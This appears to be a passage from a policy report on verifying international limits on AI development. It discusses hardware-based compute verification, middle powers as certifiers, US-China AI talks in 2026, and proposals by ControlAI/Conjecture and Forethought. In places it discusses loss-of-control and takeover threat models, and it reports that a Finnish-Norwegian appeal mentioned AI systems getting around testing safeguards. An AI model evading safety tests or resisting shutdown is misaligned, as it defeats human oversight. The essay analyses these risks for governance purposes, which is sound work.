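The draft gives inspectors extensive access to code and data, which both superpowers might refuse in their most secret facilities. In their 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues look for a way around this problem. They deliberately choose difficult assumptions, namely that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

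Under the scheme, data centres would install verification hardware that does one narrow job, so both sides could examine and trust it more easily. The United States and China would also set up a data centre that both had verified, where computers could process one side's secret material without revealing it to the other.

The devices could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the chips' work as it happens. Inspectors would later pick portions of the record at random, and the owner would send the encrypted code and data for those portions to the shared data centre. Its computers would repeat the work, compare the fingerprints and report only whether they match. Suppose the record has 10,000 portions and the centre repeats 100. If 5% of the record's portions are false, the chance that the centre finds none of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 37%, so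 catching a small fraud reliably takes a larger sample.

Repeating 1% of a run takes little computing power. For the largest run that Scher and colleagues would allow, it would take 16 H100s about a week. To check every run in both countries, a host would need many more chips and excellent security, but it would not have to be an AI power.

A middle power could plausibly host the shared data centre, and Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral version of such a centre. The host would supply land, electricity and guards without holding the keys to the data. But the host could cut the power or seize the building, which both superpowers would worry about in a crisis.

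Companies in a third country could build the verification devices, and laboratories there could take samples apart to certify that the devices contain nothing extra. The superpowers would surely run their own tests, so the third country's certificate would mainly reassure everyone else.

The results would be the easiest thing to share. A report that the fingerprints matched contains no code or model weights, so the centre could send it to every member without giving away much. The superpowers might still object, because they could no longer settle a violation quietly. The reports would also cover only chips with the devices installed, so other members would learn nothing about a hidden data centre.

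### Tran's case for the middleman

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, expects middle powers to gain influence from roles like these. Nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their outputs, and even complete access to a model's weights may not explain them. One image classifier labeled huskies as wolves because the pictures had snow in the background. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as they approve medicines without fully understanding how each one works. Tran concludes that whoever runs trusted procedures gains authority, and that capable middle powers can certify what the superpowers cannot credibly verify about each other.

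The argument is convincing for products but less so for a treaty. A hospital that cannot understand a model needs someone to vouch for the model. To find out whether a state is secretly training a model, inspectors need to find the chips and establish what they are used for, which does not require understanding the model. The United States and China can do much of this inspection work themselves, and would do so under the draft agreement.

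A certifier must also be willing to report bad news about a powerful country. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is cheating. If a certifier would expose cheating nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers China's estimate to about 2%. If American pressure reduces that to three times out of ten, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 15%. Certification is therefore most useful when it comes from countries that can anger Washington and Beijing without serious harm to themselves.

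### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore has shown that it can bring the two sides together. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting of AI researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, which led to the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research. That December it was among the first countries to join the American-led Pax Silica. Tran calls this approach selective alignment, in which a country works with each power on particular tasks without fully joining either camp.

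Singapore has other assets that would suit a host or certifier. It is a hub for undersea data cables, and industry groups have adopted its 2019 framework for governing AI. But China has reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality, both because of Pax Silica and because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run many of the country's large data centres. Agreeing on research priorities is also a much smaller concession for a superpower than admitting inspectors, since nobody had to reveal a secret to sign the Consensus.

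South Korea's AI Framework Act of January 2025 requires companies to manage the risks of high-impact systems. Tran thinks the law gives the country more credibility in international talks. But like the EU's AI Act, it checks developers rather than states.

South Korea's chip industry might help check whether states are complying with the agreement. According to a projection that Tran cites, the country produces more than 60% of the world's memory chips. Every AI chip needs a lot of memory (an H100 has 80 gigabytes), so inspectors could compare memory sales with the chip registers. If chipmakers bought 80 million gigabytes for AI chips, enough for a million H100s, but members had registered the equivalent of only 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 100,000. South Korea could do this calculation without entering anyone's data centre. The method is hypothetical, and it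 would miss any AI chips that use Chinese memory, so it would probably be better for checking the United States than for checking China.

Publishing such a discrepancy would be risky for South Korea. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. Its two main chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have also relied on American waivers to supply equipment to their Chinese factories, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran thinks this dependence on both countries gives South Korea bargaining power, because neither wants to push it towards the other. That may help South Korea negotiate exemptions, but it is less useful for inspections, which might require it to accuse one of the two countries of cheating.

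Tran's third case, India, has influenced how governments talk about AI, for example by putting development on the G20's agenda in 2023. No middle power inspected an American or Chinese program in any of the three cases. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies in advance. The evidence indicates that these countries can convene talks and spread standards, but whether the superpowers would let them inspect anything remains untested.

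### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks did not cover chip export controls.

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week ended with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November. The two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence each government published on the dialogue. Neither sentence mentions any other country, and the two are almost identical, except that the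 American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, instead of "AI".

Bessent then said that the November dialogue in Shenzhen would cover both the alert channel and sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met there on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

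The next day Bessent was more specific. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He insisted that competition would not affect this promise. Three days before the summit, though, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

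The two governments have not announced a way to verify any of this. The alert channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents. The military promise is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they compare, and see only limited prospects for verifying them even after five years of serious work. Rules on data centres would be a better subject for a treaty, but the leaders do not appear to have discussed any.

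The reports of both summits mention no role for other states. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi were also due to meet Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, mainly to discuss nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, so a request for an international inspectorate would probably have been poorly received. Middle powers may have a better opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

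The talks could still lead toward the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would be built up in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. An alert channel and shared testing methods would fit the early stages, although neither government has said it intends to go further.

### Is a two-party deal better than none?

Middle powers have good reason to complain about an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could keep using theirs, while a country without one could not legally train an equivalent. The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the two countries would presumably decide when that was. Rival superpowers have worked together before to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so other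 states cannot assume that mistrust between Washington and Beijing will protect them.

On the other hand, the agreement would stop either superpower from turning its present lead into a decisive one. Having to ask two foreign inspectors for permission is humiliating and could be expensive, but it is much better than being at the mercy of a single country with superintelligence. The agreement would also protect countries without a seat on the council against accidents.

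The earlier model can include the complaint as an extra cost, *E*, of living under rules that two other governments control. A state should then accept the deal when

d(pD + qC) − (1 − f)B > E.

The government that distrusted the likely winner gained 4 units from limits and lost 3, so it would accept the deal if *E* were below 1. The government that saw both dangers as moderate gained 3.5 for the same loss, so it would accept only if *E* were below 0.5. If the superpowers shared more of AI's benefits, raising *f* from 0.7 to 0.8, both governments could tolerate one more unit of *E*. But if the first government suspected that the superpowers would overlook each other's violations, it might lower *d* from 0.5 to 0.4, and it would then accept only if *E* were below 0.2.

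The superpowers also need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect influence, benefits and, if necessary, sanctions to bring nearly everyone in. But countries with important researchers, data centres or chipmaking equipment could ask in return for the results of every inspection, posts for their own experts in the technical body, and a rule that no state can block an inspection of its own territory. None of these requires a seat on the council, so the two superpowers could still change the training limits quickly.

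With those changes, a government that takes the risks seriously would have a strong case for accepting a deal led by the two superpowers, and even without the changes the deal may be better than an open race. It is less certain that such a deal would be the quickest to agree. Two governments can usually settle a text faster than fifty, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither superpower yet has the political will for a halt. After three meetings in 2026 with no middle power involved, Trump and Xi had agreed only on a dialogue, an alert channel and a promise that nobody can check.

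## An agreement that middle powers could start without the superpowers

The United States and China may take years to agree on real limits, if they ever do. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, from the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture, think other countries should not wait. In December 2025 they published a forecast of the AI race, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They then proposed an agreement that middle powers could bring into force by themselves and later use to pressure both superpowers.

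### How a small lead could become a permanent one

The forecast depends on one variable, how good a country's best AI is at AI research. It predicts a feedback loop in which whoever automates that research first keeps extending their lead.

Whether that happens depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader's ability is 100 and its rival's is 90. If each improves in proportion to its present ability and doubles every year, the leader will still be 11% ahead in ten years. But suppose improvement is proportional to the square of ability, because each gain also makes the next one come faster. Ability after *t* years is then

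A(t) = 1 / (1/A₀ − kt),

where A₀ is the starting ability and *k* sets the pace. With *k* at 0.005 the leader again doubles in the first year, but after 1.8 years it reaches 1,000 and its rival only 474. Amadori and colleagues need something like this second case. Shortages of chips or electricity might keep progress closer to the first, and spies who copied the leader's methods would narrow the gap in either.

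They also assume that a country can turn a research lead into overwhelming military power, and that governments fail to agree on limits. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race, and the race could end in three ways. One superpower may come to dominate the world permanently. One may lose control of its AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or the trailing superpower may see that it is about to lose and attack while it still can, starting a major war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a similar forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect great powers to attack a rival's data centres, through cyberattacks or even bombing, before the rival can build superintelligence.

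An attack is most likely if the leading superpower fails to hide its progress, which is a problem for supporters of verification. Monitoring helps to deter cheating on an agreed limit, but without a limit, good evidence that one superpower is about to win might persuade the other to strike. A middle power that gathered and published such evidence could make war more likely.

Amadori and colleagues don't forecast in detail what would happen if AI stops improving before it can automate its own research, but they still expect trouble from new weapons that weaken nuclear deterrence, mass manipulation of voters, and unemployment that concentrates power among a few people. Middle powers would be especially exposed, because American and Chinese companies would be automating their economies. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the group's remedy but shares this worry.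 A superpower can tax its AI companies and support the workers they replace, while a middle power has little power over a foreign company. But cutting economic ties with both superpowers would make little sense as a response to lost income, so the case for the agreement depends on fast AI progress.

### The Vassal's Wager

"Vassal's Wager" is Amadori and colleagues' name for allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. Chatham House describes a milder version, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs. That can be sensible if AI is only an important industry. If the race ends in superintelligence, siding with a superpower works only if that superpower gets there first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war with its rival, and then respects the middle power's independence when nothing forces it to.

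Suppose the chances of these four things are 50%, 70%, 80% and 80%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The wager then pays off with probability

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

Even if the ally were certain to get there first, the figure would rise only to 45%.

These invented numbers make the wager look bad, but a country that refuses it faces the same risks of war and lost control, and the winner may treat it worse than a loyal ally. Refusing makes sense only if the country has an alternative that makes the race less dangerous. The authors doubt that any middle power has such an alternative on its own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' programs by withholding supplies, but probably only for a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define which research would trigger an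 attack. It also could not carry out the threat gradually, so the superpowers might not believe it.

### Rising penalties for staying outside

The proposed agreement has no inspection system, so members would have to borrow one. The proposal suggests Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which cover training, chips and research. MIRI, the institute where that draft was written, expects the United States and China to join early. Amadori and colleagues try to explain how other countries could pressure them to join.

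Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members. If a country outside the agreement moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut it off from their economies altogether.

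The middle powers would agree in advance on which steps by a superpower trigger which penalties, and all would impose them together. A superpower would then know the penalty for each step, and could not easily single out one country for retaliation. The stated justification for such severe measures is that an AI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, may have a single permanent winner.

In extreme cases, members could treat another state's AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim the right to defend themselves before the research succeeds. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers already dispute whether that covers attacks that have not begun. Applying it to a training run would require a very broad reading.

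The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a country could sign and see who else was willing without bearing the economic burden of sanctions or provoking anyone. Amadori and colleagues hope that each new member would then make staying out more harmful. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, and they expect the rest to follow.

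### Which countries could bring it into force

In October 2025 the IMF estimated world output for the year at about $117 trillion, and the UN projected world population at about 8.2 billion. Signatories would therefore together need about $23 trillion in output and 1.65 billion people. The table uses the same IMF and UN figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Signatories | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | People (millions) | Share of world population | In force? |
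|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 33.5 | 29% | 735 | 9% | No |
| These five and India | 37.6 | 32% | 2,200 | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India alone | 25.2 | 22% | 1,910 | 23% | Yes |
| The five with Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 35.6 | 30% | 1,510 | 18% | No |
| The five with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 37.9 | 32% | 1,730 | 21% | Yes |

The rich countries pass the GDP test easily but fall more than 900 million people short on the population test. India alone would fill that gap. Without India, the rich countries would need at least four more countries, because Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the most populous remaining countries other than the superpowers, don't have enough people between them. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil also joined China's new AI organisation in July 2026, so they may be reluctant to impose sanctions on China.

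Countries that mainly want access to AI, such as India, could therefore decide whether an agreement designed by people who fear AI takes effect. In the earlier model, a government with moderate fears rejected limits if it expected large benefits from AI, as a large developing country might (*B* = 20). It would sign only if it could keep more than about 83% of those benefits.

The import restrictions would make this harder. India would have to limit its use of American AI services from the start unless the United States had joined. MIRI suggests attracting poorer countries by offering them access to the members' computing clusters, but its version of the agreement includes the superpowers. A coalition without them would have much less computing power to share.

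Members that did sign might still want different things. Suppose the United States offered, after a year of sanctions, to let foreign experts test all its most advanced models. A government worried mainly about accidents might accept, while one that feared domination would want the training itself to stop and would keep the sanctions on. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, might prefer to penalise only China. Fixing the red lines in advance, as proposed, would prevent some of these quarrels, but members would first have to agree on what the lines should be.

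The two thresholds also don't take into account who controls the supply of chips. Taiwan has less than 1% of the world's GDP and about 0.3% of its population, but makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. The agreement could enter into force without Taiwan, but the agreement's chip embargo would then be weak.

### Catching a superpower that refuses inspection

The coalition's inspectors could not enter an American or Chinese data centre until that country joined. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) thinks the coalition could still learn a good deal from satellites and supply chains, because large AI data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the UAE. ASML and the South Korean memory makers could also report what they sold and to whom.

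Some evidence would have to come from people. MIRI's draft provides for shared intelligence and for protection and asylum for whistleblowers. These provisions are in Article X, just outside the range of articles that Amadori and colleagues suggest borrowing, but a coalition monitoring non-members would need them more than most of the other provisions.

Finding a large data centre would still not show what it was doing. At the density of the Gulf projects, a one-gigawatt site holds about 350,000 chips. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in

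10^24 / (350,000 × 10^15) ≈ 2,900 seconds,

or about 48 minutes. No satellite could distinguish those minutes from an ordinary morning of answering customers' questions.

The coalition could avoid this by treating a refusal to allow inspections as a breach, since refusal is public and easy to prove. But both superpowers would then be in breach on the first day, and careful programs would be penalized as heavily as reckless ones. Before imposing an embargo, members would presumably want evidence of dangerous research, and the member with the most to lose from the embargo would have a reason to call that evidence too weak.

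### Whether the coalition could hold

American officials could weaken the coalition by persuading a single member to leave. In a group made up of India and the five rich members, India's departure would cut the population share from 27% to 9%. *Power in the Twenty-First Century*, from the French economics forum Les Rencontres Économiques, argues that Washington has more leverage when it bargains with countries one at a time, and that a coalition in which everyone has a veto "moves at the speed of its least ambitious member". Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, doubts that middle powers share enough ideology to sustain a deep alliance.

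Leicht says the agreement requires full commitment, gives members no way to back out, and offers large rewards for defecting. He credits the group with honesty about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks governments with little money or influence to spare would see the agreement as sacrificing their interests to a global mission. He also expects Americans to see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent.

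In reply to critics, one author has conceded that the first version did not deal with pressure on individual members. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. He also thought leaders would hold firm if they sincerely believed that superintelligence would bring extinction or the end of their states' independence, but that leaders with weaker motives would give in easily.

The earlier model can show how much this belief matters. Let *s* be the chance that the pressure works and *K* the cost of sanctions and retaliation, which members pay either way. If failure means no limits at all, a government whose support is essential should take part when

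s[d(pD + qC) − (1 − f)B] > K.

The government that saw both dangers as moderate had a net gain of 0.5 units from limits. If the coalition has a 30% chance of success, that government should accept a loss of no more than 0.15 units, or 1.5% of what it expects from AI. A government that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50% and of catastrophe at 30%, with the other values unchanged, gains 22 units from limits, so it should accept a loss of up to 6.6 units. This more worried government would put up with a severe trade war, while the one that saw moderate dangers would probably give up at the first serious tariff. The difference would soon matter for Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States.

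A country whose support is not essential can more easily avoid imposing sanctions, because it still benefits from the safety if others impose them. The 20% thresholds reduce this problem by ensuring that no country imposes sanctions alone, but the problem remains once the agreement is in force.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed treaty to wartime alliances, in which bitter rivals have fought a common enemy. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and Americans paid because they thought the threat was serious. MIRI expects stopping superintelligence to cost much less. But a wartime enemy is usually easy to identify, whereas here the threat would be a program that many people expect to make them rich.

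#### Time, chips and war

A chip embargo would also lose force over time. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, argues that the United States cannot build military-grade AI in isolation, which suggests that its partners have some leverage today. MIRI notes that China's attempts to copy each stage of chipmaking are progressing slowly, and that existing chips wear out. Suppose a superpower cut off from new chips loses 20% of its computing power each year. After three years it has about half left. If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the remaining chips can do

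0.8³ × 3³ ≈ 14

times as much as the full stock could at the start. The embargo would slow the superpower down compared with one that kept buying chips, but it would not stop it.

Amadori and colleagues accept that timing is critical. They think diplomacy and trade might be enough if countries act early. But a government that believes superintelligence is close may tolerate enormous losses for a chance at total victory. In that case, the harshest economic penalties would mainly give members time to prepare military deterrence. The author who replied to critics thought such deterrence had a good chance of working.

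The threat to attack is the hardest part to reconcile with the group's forecast, which lists a pre-emptive attack by a trailing superpower among the disasters to avoid and calls nuclear threats against AI programs very shaky. An attack by the coalition would risk the same war. Clear red lines agreed in advance might make the threat more believable than one improvised by a single frightened government. But the coalition could see a program only from outside, and it could start a war by mistaking ordinary computing for a breach of those red lines.

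Middle powers may have a gentler way than sanctions to change a superpower's mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interest once the expected harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of supremacy. Convincing evidence that nobody can control superintelligence would also make racing less attractive. Middle powers could help produce that evidence, and unlike an embargo, it would not become less effective as the superpowers built their own chip factories.

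### Forethought's advice to help the Americans

The research group Forethought would use the same supply chains for nearly the opposite purpose. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States might end up producing 99% of world GDP. But it also thinks China could still win, so the United States needs its allies now. Forethought argues that these allies should help the United States and, in return, insist that their companies get frontier AI on the same terms as American ones and that their armed forces get comparable access.

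Middle powers need an alternative if Washington refuses, and Forethought sees China as the only one. They would have to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far from politically acceptable today. Later they might demand "kill switches", arrangements that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise of access.

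If access is not enough to keep middle powers strong, Forethought wants them to demand a pause. The United States might refuse, in which case Forethought would have them ask for a superintelligence that will not help anyone overpower other countries. Americans could still become very rich, but they could not use their AI to conquer an ally.

Such a promise would be extremely hard to verify. It would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. Inspectors would have to predict whether people and other AIs could overpower the system, which they could not settle by checking a training run. Forethought compares this prediction to judging "who would win this civil war". The United States would also have to give an AI permanent control over some of its military power, which voters might well find insane. Forethought therefore suggests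 starting with smaller demands, such as published rules for the powerful AI that the American government uses.

This plan improves on the Vassal's Wager because it tries to secure good treatment before the ally wins. In the earlier model, it lowers *D*, the loss from someone else's decisive lead, and could do so without sanctions. But it does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of losing control is 5% and the loss would be 100, the expected loss is still 5, and helping the United States go faster could increase it. A government that trusts the technology but not the Americans has reason to prefer Forethought's advice, while one that fears the technology itself would do better with the coalition if it thinks the coalition has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

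Forethought's plan is also less peaceful than it looks, because the allies would have to threaten to destroy American data centres when the United States was close to its strongest. That threat is as dangerous as the coalition's claim of self-defence.

### How close governments have come

No government appears to have endorsed either plan. The nearest official initiative came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Estonia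 and the Netherlands. By the next day, the count had reached 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing goes further than Britain's voluntary checks, but it is still developer evaluation. An oversight body could in principle do more, but Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that the day after the launch, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, wanted every country to bar AI companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This resembles the coalition's import restrictions, but it would let a safe American company keep selling even if its government had signed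 nothing.

Miotti reports more direct support from legislators. More than 150 in Britain and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, up to a ban on superintelligence, but their governments have not adopted that position. In the same article, Miotti asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty, so even a co-author of the middle-power plan would prefer the United States to act first.

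Several governments already follow parts of Forethought's advice by hosting American data centres or joining the American-led supply-chain group. The Netherlands has supported both sides of the argument, joining that group in June and backing the Finnish-Norwegian appeal in September. Neither step has so far required it to withhold an ASML machine from the United States.
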